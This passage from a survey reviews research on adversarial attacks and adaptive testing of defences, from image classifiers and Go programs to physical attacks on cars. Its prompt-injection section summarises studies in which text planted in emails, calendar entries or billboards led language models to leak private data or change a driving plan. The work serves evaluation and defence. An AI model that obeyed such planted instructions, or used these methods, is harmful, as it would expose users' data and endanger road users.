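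The two defences that did not rely on the effect both used adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly generates attacks on the current version of the model and trains it to classify them correctly. Athalye and colleagues could not push accuracy below what the designers had claimed, but even the better defence classified only 47% of attacked images correctly. An ordinary model classifies about 95% of unaltered images correctly. Adding the colour coding to adversarial training made the defence less effective, because the designers had trained the model against a weak attack.

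Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues returned to the problem in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), when nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. They chose thirteen published defences whose creators claimed they could withstand an attacker who knew the whole model, and broke all thirteen. Most were no more accurate under attack than a baseline model.

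The designers' own tests had often failed to expose weaknesses because the designers reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the designers'. One of the thirteen defences deliberately disrupted the gradient, two years after the earlier study had shown why this fails.

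Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different strategies, so the result is not a failure rate for all published defences. However, they reported every defence they had selected, and the designers of twelve agreed that the attacks worked, while the designers of the thirteenth did not reply. The researchers concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen.

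### Language models that read untrusted text

An attacker can hide instructions in the email or web pages that a language model handles for a user. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It works because current models do not reliably separate the user's commands from the text they are processing.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tested its Gemini models. Each test used an invented conversation that contained private information, such as a passport number. The user then asked the model to summarise an email or calendar entry that contained the attacker's text. The attack succeeded if the model passed the private information to the attacker. Against Gemini 2.0 with no defences, at least one of three automated attack methods succeeded in more than 70% of conversations in every setting.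 Developing a highly successful attack text cost less than $10.

This attacker cannot see the conversation beforehand and has to write one text that works in as many conversations as possible. Shi and colleagues therefore scored each method by its single best text. The image-by-image figure would have overstated the danger here, because it applies to an attacker who can choose a different text for each conversation.

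Shi and colleagues tested eight defences. Some added warnings or other safeguards to the model's input, and others were meant to detect that an attack had taken place. The team attacked each defence first with texts developed against the undefended model and then with new texts developed against that defence. The new texts did at least as well as the old ones in 16 of the 24 combinations of defence and attack method, and worse in the other eight. The team suspects that in those eight the defence made it harder to search for new texts without removing the weakness, much as obfuscated gradients do with images. Testers should therefore try the old attacks as well as the adaptive ones.

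Google trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that had worked. When the team reused 1,799 prompts with texts developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. That test alone would have overstated the new model's robustness, because new attacks using the most effective method still succeeded 53.6% of the time in the email task, down from 99.8%, and 94.6% of the time in the calendar task, down from 100%. The training had included attacks through the email function but none through the calendar, so the protection may not have fully extended to an unfamiliar tool. It did extend to the calendar task for another method, whose success rate there fell from 98.6% to zero.

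Adding a warning not to reveal private information cut the 94.6% to 6.2%, but the warning could get in the way because users sometimes want an assistant to share private information. Google's public products have safeguards that these tests left out.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve defences built by other teams. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a model break its rules. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2% on a fixed benchmark to 96% under adaptive attack. Attacks succeeded less often against PIGuard, a filter that screens incoming text, than against the other filters,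 but still worked 71% of the time. The tests used different benchmarks, so these figures cannot be used to rank the defences.

Knowing how a defence worked helped attackers less than one might expect. A defence called MELON runs the model a second time with a hidden task and compares the two runs. An automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of this method and 95% of the time with full knowledge. Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

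Nicholas Carlini co-wrote this study and those of 2018 and 2020, and few attackers have that much practice. Other teams have since also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, though by smaller margins. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the highest success rate, averaged across defences on one small model, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones.

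### The 2026 tests

The newest models are much harder for people to attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3% succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers share the attacks with the developers and, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), have held the contest repeatedly since late 2025. By autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of transfer attacks from the contest (attacks built on one model and tried on another) succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

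That last figure comes from *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), who doubted that the problem was solved. Their team at Google DeepMind built an attacker out of many AI agents that share notes as they search. The agents tried to make the model use one harmless tool unrelated to the user's request. This tests whether a model ignores stray instructions, separately from whether it recognises dangerous ones. The agents still found attacks that worked on the most robust models, and every model became less resistant as the attacker became more capable. Software now does much of the adapting that Tramèr and colleagues thought would always need an expert, at least for language models. The tests left out Gemini's external protections, as did those in the 2025 report.

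A low success rate per attempt is also less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be more than 99%, so some tasks must have been much harder to attack than others.

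A failed attack is weak evidence that a defence is robust. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on a defence for language models, ran a published adaptive attack against several defended models. In most cases the attack never had even a partial success to learn from, so it could not improve. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness, because a better attack might have worked. Kurakin and colleagues report that most researchers keep their attack software private to prevent misuse, so nobody else can rerun an adaptive test when a new model comes out. The one public attacker available to Kurakin's team had very little success even against older models.

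Defences outside the model have done better so far. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine defended systems. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each reply before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The testers planted the secrets themselves, so the secrets may have been unusually easy for the filter to catch.

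Narisetty and colleagues tested rules that limit what an agent may do, regardless of the model's output. The rules cut the attackers' success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. But the researchers tried only one handwritten adaptive attack, on a small model, and they describe the result as a single data point. Waymo similarly runs a separate check on each path that its driving model generates.

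### When the defender keeps adapting

Most of these studies test a fixed defence against an attacker that adapts. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) lets both sides adapt. The attacker sends images to a classifier and receives only a label for each. The defender can watch for a series of related images, which suggests that someone is probing the system, and can refuse to answer or give a misleading answer. Attackers that adjusted to these responses got past fixed defences. The paper concludes that a defender needs to strengthen the model, respond to probing, and keep adjusting that response. Someone who studies robotaxis from the pavement sends no images to the company, so it may get no sign of probing.

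Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to defend programs that play the board game Go by repeatedly retraining them. The game should favour the defender, because the programs are far stronger than people and the rules limit what an opponent can do. Yet earlier researchers had trained an adversary that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games. The adversary wins by exploiting KataGo's misjudgement of ring-shaped groups of stones, but it loses to amateurs.

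Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they trained the program against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved program. The final program beat all eight adversaries from the earlier rounds. But the ninth adversary, trained against the final program, won 42% of games even when the program searched very deeply before each move. The researchers also trained a separate adversary with less than 5% of the computing used for the program. It won 81% of games at a moderate search depth but only 4% at a greater one, so the retraining gave some protection.

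Over the nine rounds, searching for new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. But an outside attacker needs to find only one that works. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring. People hardly notice the differences and can defend against one as easily as another, but a program trained on one version still lost to the next.

The same thing happened in KataGo's regular development. Its developer began training the program on ring positions in December 2022 and added positions from two of the researchers' newer adversaries in February 2024. The researchers then trained another adversary, which won 56% of games against the version from May 2024.

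Nine rounds cannot show that the process would go on forever. Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. Unlike Go players, road users do not have to choose from a list of legal moves, so a car company would need a far larger collection.

### Whether real attackers work this hard

The attackers in many of these tests know the defence in detail and have plenty of computing power. Gilmer and colleagues objected in 2018 that research on image defences had little to do with real threats. Well over fifty papers assumed that the attacker starts with an image chosen at random and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system in which an attacker would have to make an undetectable change and found no convincing example. They noted that knocking over a stop sign is much easier than altering it subtly and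 takes no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so self-driving cars have to cope with missing ones anyway. People have also stopped robotaxis with traffic cones, which takes no technical knowledge.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that attackers use simple tactics and that security staff therefore give adversarial examples a low priority. In slides for a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues reported that they had searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradient calculations. They also studied web pages that had left a security company's phishing detector uncertain, about 9,000 of them in July 2022 alone. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used decades-old tricks.

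This evidence has gaps, because an incident report may not reveal how the attacker prepared, and a page that fooled the detector completely would not be among the uncertain ones. The slides answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same objection for systems that detect intruders on computer networks. Outsiders normally cannot see inside these systems or send them test queries.

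Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to report what an attack requires, including money and people's time. They found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time. Expertise can matter more than calculation. For example, the winners of a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector relied only on their knowledge of the field. Apruzzese and colleagues also see value in a defence that stops only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

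The usual reply is that a defence should not depend on the attacker being lazy. Nasr and colleagues assume a well-equipped attacker because they want to measure the strength of the defence regardless of who attacks it. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence that only slows an attack from one second to ten has not made the model more robust. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues write that "real attackers will compute gradients after all", and show that this is possible even for someone who sees only a system's final answers. However, they do not report any real attacker who has done it.

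Estimates of what attackers will bother to do can also go out of date. Almost anyone can afford an attack that costs less than $10 to develop, and agents like those of Kurakin and colleagues could supply much of the skill that attackers used to need.

Both positions are reasonable because they concern different questions. An adaptive test can show that a determined person could break a defence, while incident records show what people have done so far. A company needs the records to decide which weakness to repair first, and it needs the adaptive test if it wants to claim that its system is secure.

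Attackers can also adapt without being sophisticated. The spammers in the previous section's models only changed their words, and Riley Rojas learned how Waymos behave by driving near them. Evidence from Apruzzese and colleagues suggests that few attackers calculate gradients, but it gives no reason to think that attackers fail to notice what works.

Most of these tests also examine a model by itself. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues point out in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that in practice models are part of larger systems. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers, and Apruzzese and colleagues note that a spammer has to get past all of them. A self-driving car may likewise combine its cameras with maps and other sensors, so an altered sign that fools an image classifier may not change how the car drives, and researchers have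 to test the car itself to find out.

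## Tests on real cars with altered signs and lane markings

A car's cameras record a sign many times as the car approaches, and the software can combine those images before it displays a speed limit or slows the car. Tests of every step from the camera to the wheels are slow and can be dangerous, so researchers have often tested only some of the steps.

### Stop signs and a phone camera

The best-known experiment with altered signs, reported in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017), tested two image classifiers that the researchers had built, not any car's software. They altered stop signs, filmed each sign with a smartphone fixed to a car approaching at up to 20 mph, and gave the classifier every tenth frame. The first classifier recognised an unaltered stop sign in every frame, but mistook an altered one for a speed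 limit sign in 84.8% of frames. The second misread an altered sign in 87.5% of frames.

This was easier than attacking a car because the researchers knew exactly how both classifiers worked and cut the sign out of each frame by hand before the classifier processed it. When they cropped the frames less precisely, the first classifier still gave a wrong answer 90% of the time, though not always the one they wanted.

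A car has to find the sign using an object detector, a model that locates and labels the objects in a whole scene. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two widely used detectors on Eykholt and colleagues' photographs and videos. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. The same group had already tested its own altered signs in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), and most of those stopped causing errors as the camera moved further away.

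Lu and colleagues argued that careful cropping had removed most of the changes in size and viewing angle that a real camera would record. A detector also frames a sign slightly differently each time, which might stop the alteration from working. They said nobody had yet shown a physical sign that fooled a detector, but they did not claim that detectors were immune.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, developed new alterations to stop signs to fool a detector instead of a classifier. Outdoors, the detector missed the sign in 72.5% of frames with one type of alteration and 63.5% with another. When the first type was used in a transfer attack on a second detector, that detector missed the sign in 40.2% of outdoor frames.

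Lu and colleagues' test was static because they showed a detector signs made to fool a classifier. The detectors did much worse once the attackers took them into account, just as many image defences did in computer tests. But the 2018 study did not test a car's own software either, and Eykholt and colleagues left open whether such attacks would work on real self-driving cars. Some press reports missed this. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers trick Tesla's Autopilot into veering towards oncoming traffic* said that Dawn Song, one of the researchers, had used stickers to trick "a self-driving car" into reading a stop sign as a speed limit.

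### A Tesla that followed a false lane

Tencent Keen Security Lab, a research team at the Chinese technology company Tencent, tested a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system (*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, 2019). The team made the automatic wipers start by showing the car an image. Small markings on the road made Autopilot follow a lane that did not exist, and the car crossed into the oncoming lane. The team also broke into the car's software and steered the car with a wireless gamepad.

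Tencent was a Tesla shareholder (Deng, *Tencent-backed hackers who drew praise from Elon Musk once revealed flaws*), and Musk publicly praised the work. The Register (2019) reported that Tesla had "seemingly patched the security bugs". That was true of the break-in, whose main flaw Tesla said it had fixed with updates in 2017 and 2018. But Tesla called the lane markings "not a real-world concern given that a driver can easily override Autopilot", and said that drivers should always be ready to do so.

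*Too Good to Be Safe*, a later paper by Jing, Tang and colleagues, gives more detail from tests on a Model S running 2018 software. While travelling at more than 40 km/h with automatic steering on and nobody intervening, the car moved 5.1 metres sideways and continued in the oncoming lane. The researchers blamed an overly sensitive lane detector, which accepted faint marks that a driver would hardly notice. A less sensitive detector would presumably have more trouble with worn lane lines, so the problem may be hard to fix by adjusting sensitivity alone.

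Jing and colleagues doubted that drivers would take over in time. They calculated that the swerve took 0.918 seconds, whereas drivers need 1.20 to 1.35 seconds to react to something unexpected. Their figure is probably too low, because a car driving straight would need a sideways acceleration of about 1.2 g, more than ordinary tyres can provide, to move 5.1 metres sideways that quickly. The driver would therefore have had somewhat longer, but people also pay less attention when a car steers itself. The test cannot settle the disagreement because no driver tried to take over.

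Tesla's answer also depends on having a driver, so it does not apply to the company's robotaxis. A test of 2018 software cannot show whether the robotaxis have the same weakness.

When Jing and colleagues reported the problem, Tesla confirmed that the markings could change the car's behaviour and repeated that drivers must pay attention. It did not mention a plan for a fix. The researchers said they would check later whether Autopilot had any new protection.

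### Printed speed limits on a test track

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman, which supplies electronics to carmakers, tested the sign recognition system of an unnamed production car. They had no access to the system's inner workings, so they developed altered speed limit signs using their own classifier and then tried them on the car.

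At a test range in Israel, the team drove the car past altered and ordinary signs at 30 to 70 km/h. They drove several laps over several hours, so the light and the car's position in the lane varied. About 40% of the altered signs fooled the system, and those signs fooled it on almost every lap.

The 40% would probably have been much lower if the team had picked designs at random. Instead, it first screened about 1,500 designs on another classifier and printed only a small selection. Before the screening, the researchers had expected fewer than 5% to work on an unfamiliar system. The 40% is still relevant to a patient attacker, who could also discard the failures.

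The result also depends on what the team counted as a success. They counted a false speed limit, but not a sign that produced no response, because ignoring a suspicious sign is a reasonable defence. The system also sometimes froze for about a minute, which nobody had expected, and the team counted this as a success because it put the system out of action. Someone who wanted to hide a sign would count a missing response as a success, so success rates from different studies can measure different things.

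Morgulis and colleagues recorded only the output of the sign recognition system. Their test shows that a production car could misread a printed sign, but not that the car would then change its speed.

### The "dirty road" study

Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, studied automated lane centring, a driver assistance feature that steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane. They tested OpenPilot, a system that people can install in ordinary cars. Its code is open source, so the researchers could assume an attacker who knew exactly how it worked. They considered Tencent's earlier test incomplete because it took place outside the road conditions that lane centring is designed for.

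The attack altered the appearance of the road surface so that OpenPilot would steer out of the lane. The team aimed to do this in less than 2.5 seconds, which it took as a driver's average reaction time to a hazard. Its tests used recorded driving, a simulator and a real car, but no single test included everything.

| Test | Where the altered road surface was | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 80 scenes from recorded drives | Added to the camera images | Car would have left its lane in at least 97.5% of cases |
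| Driving simulator | Part of the simulated road | Hit a barrier or an oncoming truck every time |
| Toyota Camry with OpenPilot | Nowhere: the team put the resulting errors directly into the software | Hit cardboard boxes in 10 out of 10 runs |

In the recorded scenes, the car took an average of at most 0.903 seconds to leave its lane. The researchers calculated this figure with a mathematical model of the car's motion, because a recording cannot show what the camera would have seen after the car turned. They also printed a miniature version of the altered surface and found that it misled the lane detector under 12 lighting conditions.

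The Camry drove at about 45 km/h on a little-used dead-end road with boxes beside its lane. In ten runs without the attack, it never touched the boxes. For the attack, the team fed the software a series of lane detection errors recorded in the simulator. The test shows what the car does once its lane detection has failed, but not whether a full-size altered surface would make a moving car's lane detection fail.

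The Camry runs also tested the car's other safety features. Automatic emergency braking did not activate in any of the ten collisions. The collision warning sounded in five, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, leaving a driver almost no time to react. The lane departure warning did not sound because it relied on the same faulty lane detection as the steering.

Sato and colleagues did not carry out the whole attack on a real road because OpenPilot would not engage on the Camry below about 45 km/h, and they had no private track where they could safely alter the surface. They also tested only one lane-centring system, so the results may not apply to Tesla's or General Motors' systems.

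Five existing defences that clean up the camera image, used at settings that left normal driving unaffected, still let the attack work at least 99% of the time. The researchers thought it more promising to compare the detected lane with a detailed map like the ones Waymo's cars carry, although such maps are expensive to maintain for every road a private car might use.

### Four production cars and 30 combinations

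The studies so far each tested at most one production system, so they could not show how common the weaknesses were. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at a security conference in February 2025, tested four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, the paper lists five models but does not identify the four tested.

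Wang and colleagues chose three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, including the 2018 attack by Eykholt and colleagues. All three had worked as transfer attacks in earlier tests. Nobody had released the code, so the team rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. The rebuilt versions were about as successful as the originals, or more so, on the original detectors.

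The 30 combinations consist of six altered versions of a sign for each of five pairs of car and sign. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs and one recognised both, which made five pairs. The team developed each of the three attacks on two public detectors, which made six versions of each sign.

The researchers drove past each sign three times and checked whether the dashboard displayed it when the driver would need it. The cars displayed every unaltered sign. In 28 of the 30 combinations, they also displayed every altered sign. In the other two, the attack succeeded in all three runs. Both involved stop signs and the same car, the one that could recognise both types of sign.

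Two successes out of 30 is a rate of 6.67%. The three original papers had reported success rates for transfer attacks of 18.9%, 46.1% and 89.8%, an average of 51.6%. These rates poorly predicted which attack worked on a real car. The attack with the 89.8% rate failed on all four cars, although its designers had reported success on another commercial car. The attack with the 18.9% rate produced one of the two successes.

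The two averages measure slightly different things. The earlier studies generally counted the individual video frames in which a research model missed the sign. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the car failed to display the sign at all when it was needed. Their measure is closer to what matters to a driver, and much of the gap between the averages may come from this difference in counting.

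The team also ran each test only three times, so an attack that worked half the time would have a one in eight chance of failing every run. But if many of the attacks had worked half the time, some combinations would have produced mixed results, and none did. They explained that running each test 30 times would have taken at least ten hours per car, during which the daylight would have changed.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023. This estimate is generous because it includes all the sales of five brands, although the team tested only one model from each of four of them.

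### How a car's memory protects it

The researchers suspected that the cars kept signs in memory. To test this, they parked each car, showed it an ordinary sign for one or three seconds, and then hid the sign for up to a minute. When they drove past the sign's location, three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, but these cars kept it until they had passed that location.

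This design makes sense for normal driving. A new speed limit applies only once the car has passed the sign, so the software has to store the limit until then. A lorry might also block the camera's view of a stop sign after the car has detected it.

The memory makes it much harder to hide a sign. If the car detects the sign even once on its approach, it stores the sign and the attack has failed. An attack therefore has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If the chance of hiding the sign at moment i is pᵢ and the moments are independent, the chance of hiding it throughout is

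p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Suppose an attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each of 20 moments. The chance that it works at all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A study that averaged over the video frames would report a 90% success rate for the same attack.

Wang and colleagues used this reasoning to recalculate the results of the three attacks on the research detectors they were designed for. They assumed normal driving speeds and a range of times that a car might need to store a sign.

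| Attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 (Eykholt and colleagues) | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| 2019 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| 2022 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The 2019 attack kept about half its success rate because it worked fairly well at every distance. The 2018 attack almost always hid the sign from far away but did so only 10% of the time at one closer range, so the detector had a good chance to find it. Across six other detectors, allowing for memory lowered the attacks' average success rate from 39.1% to 12.6%, much closer to the 6.67% the researchers found on real cars.

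Memory does not fully explain the differences between cars, though, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that two attacks fooled had it. Nobody outside the manufacturer knows why that car was more vulnerable, but the researchers suggest that its maker may have been trying to reduce false alarms or using an older model.

The slow speed of the test may also have helped the cars. The researchers drove at 5 mph, the limit on the parking roof they used, and started about 50 metres from the sign, so the approach took around 22 seconds. The cars with memory could store a sign after seeing it for one second, which gave them about 20 chances to store it. At normal speeds, a sign is visible for perhaps two to five seconds. With five chances, the attack in the example above would succeed 59% of the time.

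The chances are not independent either. A camera's view changes little from one moment to the next, so an attack that works at one moment will often work at the next, which raises the overall chance of hiding the sign. The example shows why averages mislead, but not how often a particular attack would work on the road.

### Why false signs are a different problem

Memory has the opposite effect when someone wants the car to detect a sign that is not there. The car then only has to make one mistake, because it stores the false sign just as it would a real one. If the chance of a false detection at moment i is qᵢ, the chance of at least one is

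1 − (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − qₙ).

If the car has a 10% chance of detecting a false sign at each of 20 independent moments, it will store the sign about 88% of the time. This memory can let a weak attempt to create a sign succeed, though it also defeats strong attempts to hide one.

The researchers compared two versions of the 2019 attack, one that hides signs and one that creates false ones. On the detector the attack was designed for, the hiding version looked about three times as effective as the creating version when they counted frames. But after they accounted for memory, the hiding version had an estimated success rate of 45.1%, compared with 87.6% for the creating version. On other detectors, the estimates were 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for creating.

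These are calculations, since Wang and colleagues only tried to hide signs from the four cars. They suggest that the 28 failures are no reason to feel safe from false signs. An attacker who learned how the memory works would have reason to switch from hiding signs to showing false ones, and a test that only hid signs would miss the new attack.

Manufacturers also face a trade-off. Requiring several detections before a car stores a sign would make false signs less likely to succeed, but it would give the car fewer chances to store a real sign that someone was trying to hide.

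The effect on misread signs, such as those in Morgulis and colleagues' test, is less clear. An attack has to work from far away if the car keeps its first reading of a sign, but if later readings replace earlier ones, the last few metres matter most for a speed limit. Wang and colleagues left this question for a separate study.

### Models that follow written instructions

A conventional sign recognition system looks for a fixed list of signs, so it should ignore a sentence on a billboard. Some newer experimental systems use vision-language models, which process images and text together and can produce a driving plan. These models can read the billboard and may treat its words as an instruction. This is a form of prompt injection, like hiding commands in an email, except that anyone can put up the text in a public place.

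*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes tests in which a model received a user's command and images from six cameras around a car. The researchers edited real street scenes to add text. In one scene, the user told the model to drive ahead, but it planned a turn because an advertisement contained a turn instruction. In another, it planned to continue despite a "Road Closed" sign.

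The second mistake is as important as the first, because a driving model has to follow road signs and so cannot protect itself by ignoring all text. It has to work out which text the car should obey. The researchers added a separate step that judged whether each piece of text was relevant and safe to follow, and this step corrected both mistakes. These were individual examples on edited images, so they do not show how often a car would make such mistakes or how well the extra step would hold up against someone trying to get past it.

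Printed text may also mislead models when a real camera captures it. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of wearable devices, cites earlier experiments in which text on physical objects did this, but notes that most research has used digital images rather than physical surroundings. Writing an instruction takes no special software, unlike making the altered signs of 2018, so this weakness could matter even if few attackers have technical skills.

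### What happens after the test

Each of these tests covers only one version of a system. A software update can remove a weakness by accident or introduce a new one. Jing and colleagues tested software from 2018 and left the follow-up for future work, so their results cannot show whether a Tesla sold a few years later would have followed the same markings.

Outsiders often cannot check whether a manufacturer has fixed a problem, because researchers may not name the car they tested. Morgulis and colleagues did not name theirs. Wang and colleagues told the manufacturers what they had found, including the maker of the vulnerable car, but did not tell readers which car it was. Leaving out the name protects the car's owners from people who might copy the attack.

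The tests also differ in how much the attackers could learn from the car. Wang and colleagues used attacks that other people had designed for research models, and did not redesign them after seeing how the four cars responded, so their 6.67% is a result for attackers who do not adapt. Jing and colleagues had the target car and could try out markings on its lane detector before putting any on the road. Their success is a good reason not to read 6.67% as the chance that an equally determined attacker would succeed against the four newer cars. It does not prove that those cars would fail, since lane detection and sign recognition are different tasks.

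To follow the feedback loop, a team would have to attack a car, wait for the manufacturer to change it, repeat the original attack and then develop a new one for the updated software. None of the tests on production cars described here went beyond the first round of attacks. The argument over stop signs in 2017 and 2018 came closest, because each side responded to the other's results, but the researchers used public models and no manufacturer changed a car between papers.

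## Tests with false obstacles that make cars brake or stop

A driving system can mistakenly brake for something that isn't an obstacle, such as a picture of a person, or fail to brake for a real obstacle. With the same sensors and software, a developer can usually reduce one kind of mistake only by increasing the other.

| Error | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| False braking | The car stops for a person printed on a poster | Passengers lose time, traffic backs up, and a vehicle behind may hit the car |
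| Missed obstacle | The car waits for more evidence and hits a real person | Somebody may be injured or killed |

Suppose the car estimates a probability p that a figure ahead is a real person. If hitting a person costs M and stopping for nothing costs F, braking is the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F/(F + M).

If M is 1,000 times F, the car should brake whenever p is above about 0.1%. So it should brake for a figure with a 2% chance of being real, even though 98 out of 100 such figures would be pictures.

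This calculation changes when someone is trying to make cars stop. Putting more pictures of people on the street lowers p, because any given figure is less likely to be real. Putting them where a sudden stop is dangerous raises F. If M were only 10 times F, the threshold would be about 9%, and the car should keep driving towards a figure with a 2% chance of being real, even though 2 out of 100 such figures would be people.

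In May 2024, US regulators began investigating Zoox, Amazon's self-driving unit, after unexpected braking led to two rear-end collisions that injured motorcyclists, Claims Journal (2025) reported. Zoox later recalled 258 vehicles that could brake hard when a motorcyclist came up quickly from behind or a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk, according to NHTSA (2025). It had updated the software on its driverless cars by November 2024, four months before the recall notice. Nobody had tried to trick these cars; the software overreacted to real riders. For the investigation, NHTSA obtained Zoox's records of hard braking, which outside researchers normally cannot get.

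### Projected people and signs

In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested how driver assistance systems react to images without depth, which they called phantoms. They used a Tesla Model X with two generations of Autopilot hardware, HW2.5 and HW3, and a Mobileye 630, a device that alerts the driver to hazards and speed limits. The images came from a projector or from a screen showing an advertisement, and some appeared for only a fraction of a second.

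| System | Image | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, HW2.5 | Pedestrian projected onto the road | Braked, slowing from 18 to 14 mph |
| Tesla, HW3 | Stop sign inserted into a video advertisement | Stopped in the road |
| Mobileye 630 | Projected speed limit sign | Gave the driver the wrong speed limit |
| Mobileye 630 | Road sign inserted into a video advertisement | Gave a false alert |

The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which should have found nothing where the pedestrian appeared. Nassi and colleagues could not inspect Tesla's software, but they guess that the car braked anyway because of a "better safe than sorry" policy of braking even when only the camera detects an object. They do not consider the problem an ordinary bug, because nobody had trained the detectors to tell real objects from pictures of them. The detectors therefore classified a picture with the right shape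 and colours as a real object.

The Tesla tests took place on closed roads, and the projections worked only at night. The researchers used a television-sized screen in place of a billboard. They expected the method to work with a real highway billboard but did not try it.

The researchers emailed Tesla and Mobileye about their findings between May and October 2020. Tesla replied that Autopilot was "intended for use only with a fully attentive driver", according to *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a WIRED article reposted by Ben-Gurion University. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, answered that drivers do not pay full attention in practice. Neither company answered WIRED's questions.

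Tesla had made the same argument about the false lane markings, but an attentive driver helps less here. A driver can stop a car from steering into the wrong lane, but by the time they notice the car braking for a phantom, it has already slowed and the driver behind has to react.

These tests date from 2020, and Tesla has since stopped using radar and now relies only on cameras, according to InsideEVs. Newer software may be better at recognising a picture, but it has no radar to check the camera against. The tests therefore cannot show how a current Tesla would respond.

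### Checking whether a sign is real

Nassi and colleagues also built a check called GhostBusters, which uses only the camera. Four small models each examine one aspect of a detected sign:

- **Light:** whether the sign is unusually bright.
- **Surface:** whether bricks or leaves show through it.
- **Context:** whether a sign would normally be in that place.
- **Depth:** whether the image shifts as a real scene would when the car moves.

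Another model combines their outputs to classify the sign as real or phantom. Nassi and colleagues report that, in tests, the check detected 99.4% of the phantoms without rejecting any real signs. A single model trained for the same job detected 97.6%. The check took about a thousandth of a second per sign, fast enough to use while driving.

The check rejected no real signs, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the team chose the check's settings to produce that result. The test also had only 5,108 images, including the phantoms. Even if all of them had been real signs, zero rejections would be consistent with a true rate of up to about one in 1,700. A large fleet passes millions of signs, so that rate could mean thousands of ignored signs. The phantoms were all projected road signs, so the result does not show that the check would recognise a false pedestrian.

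The researchers did consider an attacker who knew about the check. They tried eight existing attack methods on it, and the four models together resisted them far better than any one model did alone. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because in the same year Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences whose designers had also tried adaptive attacks on them.

### Stopping for objects beside the road

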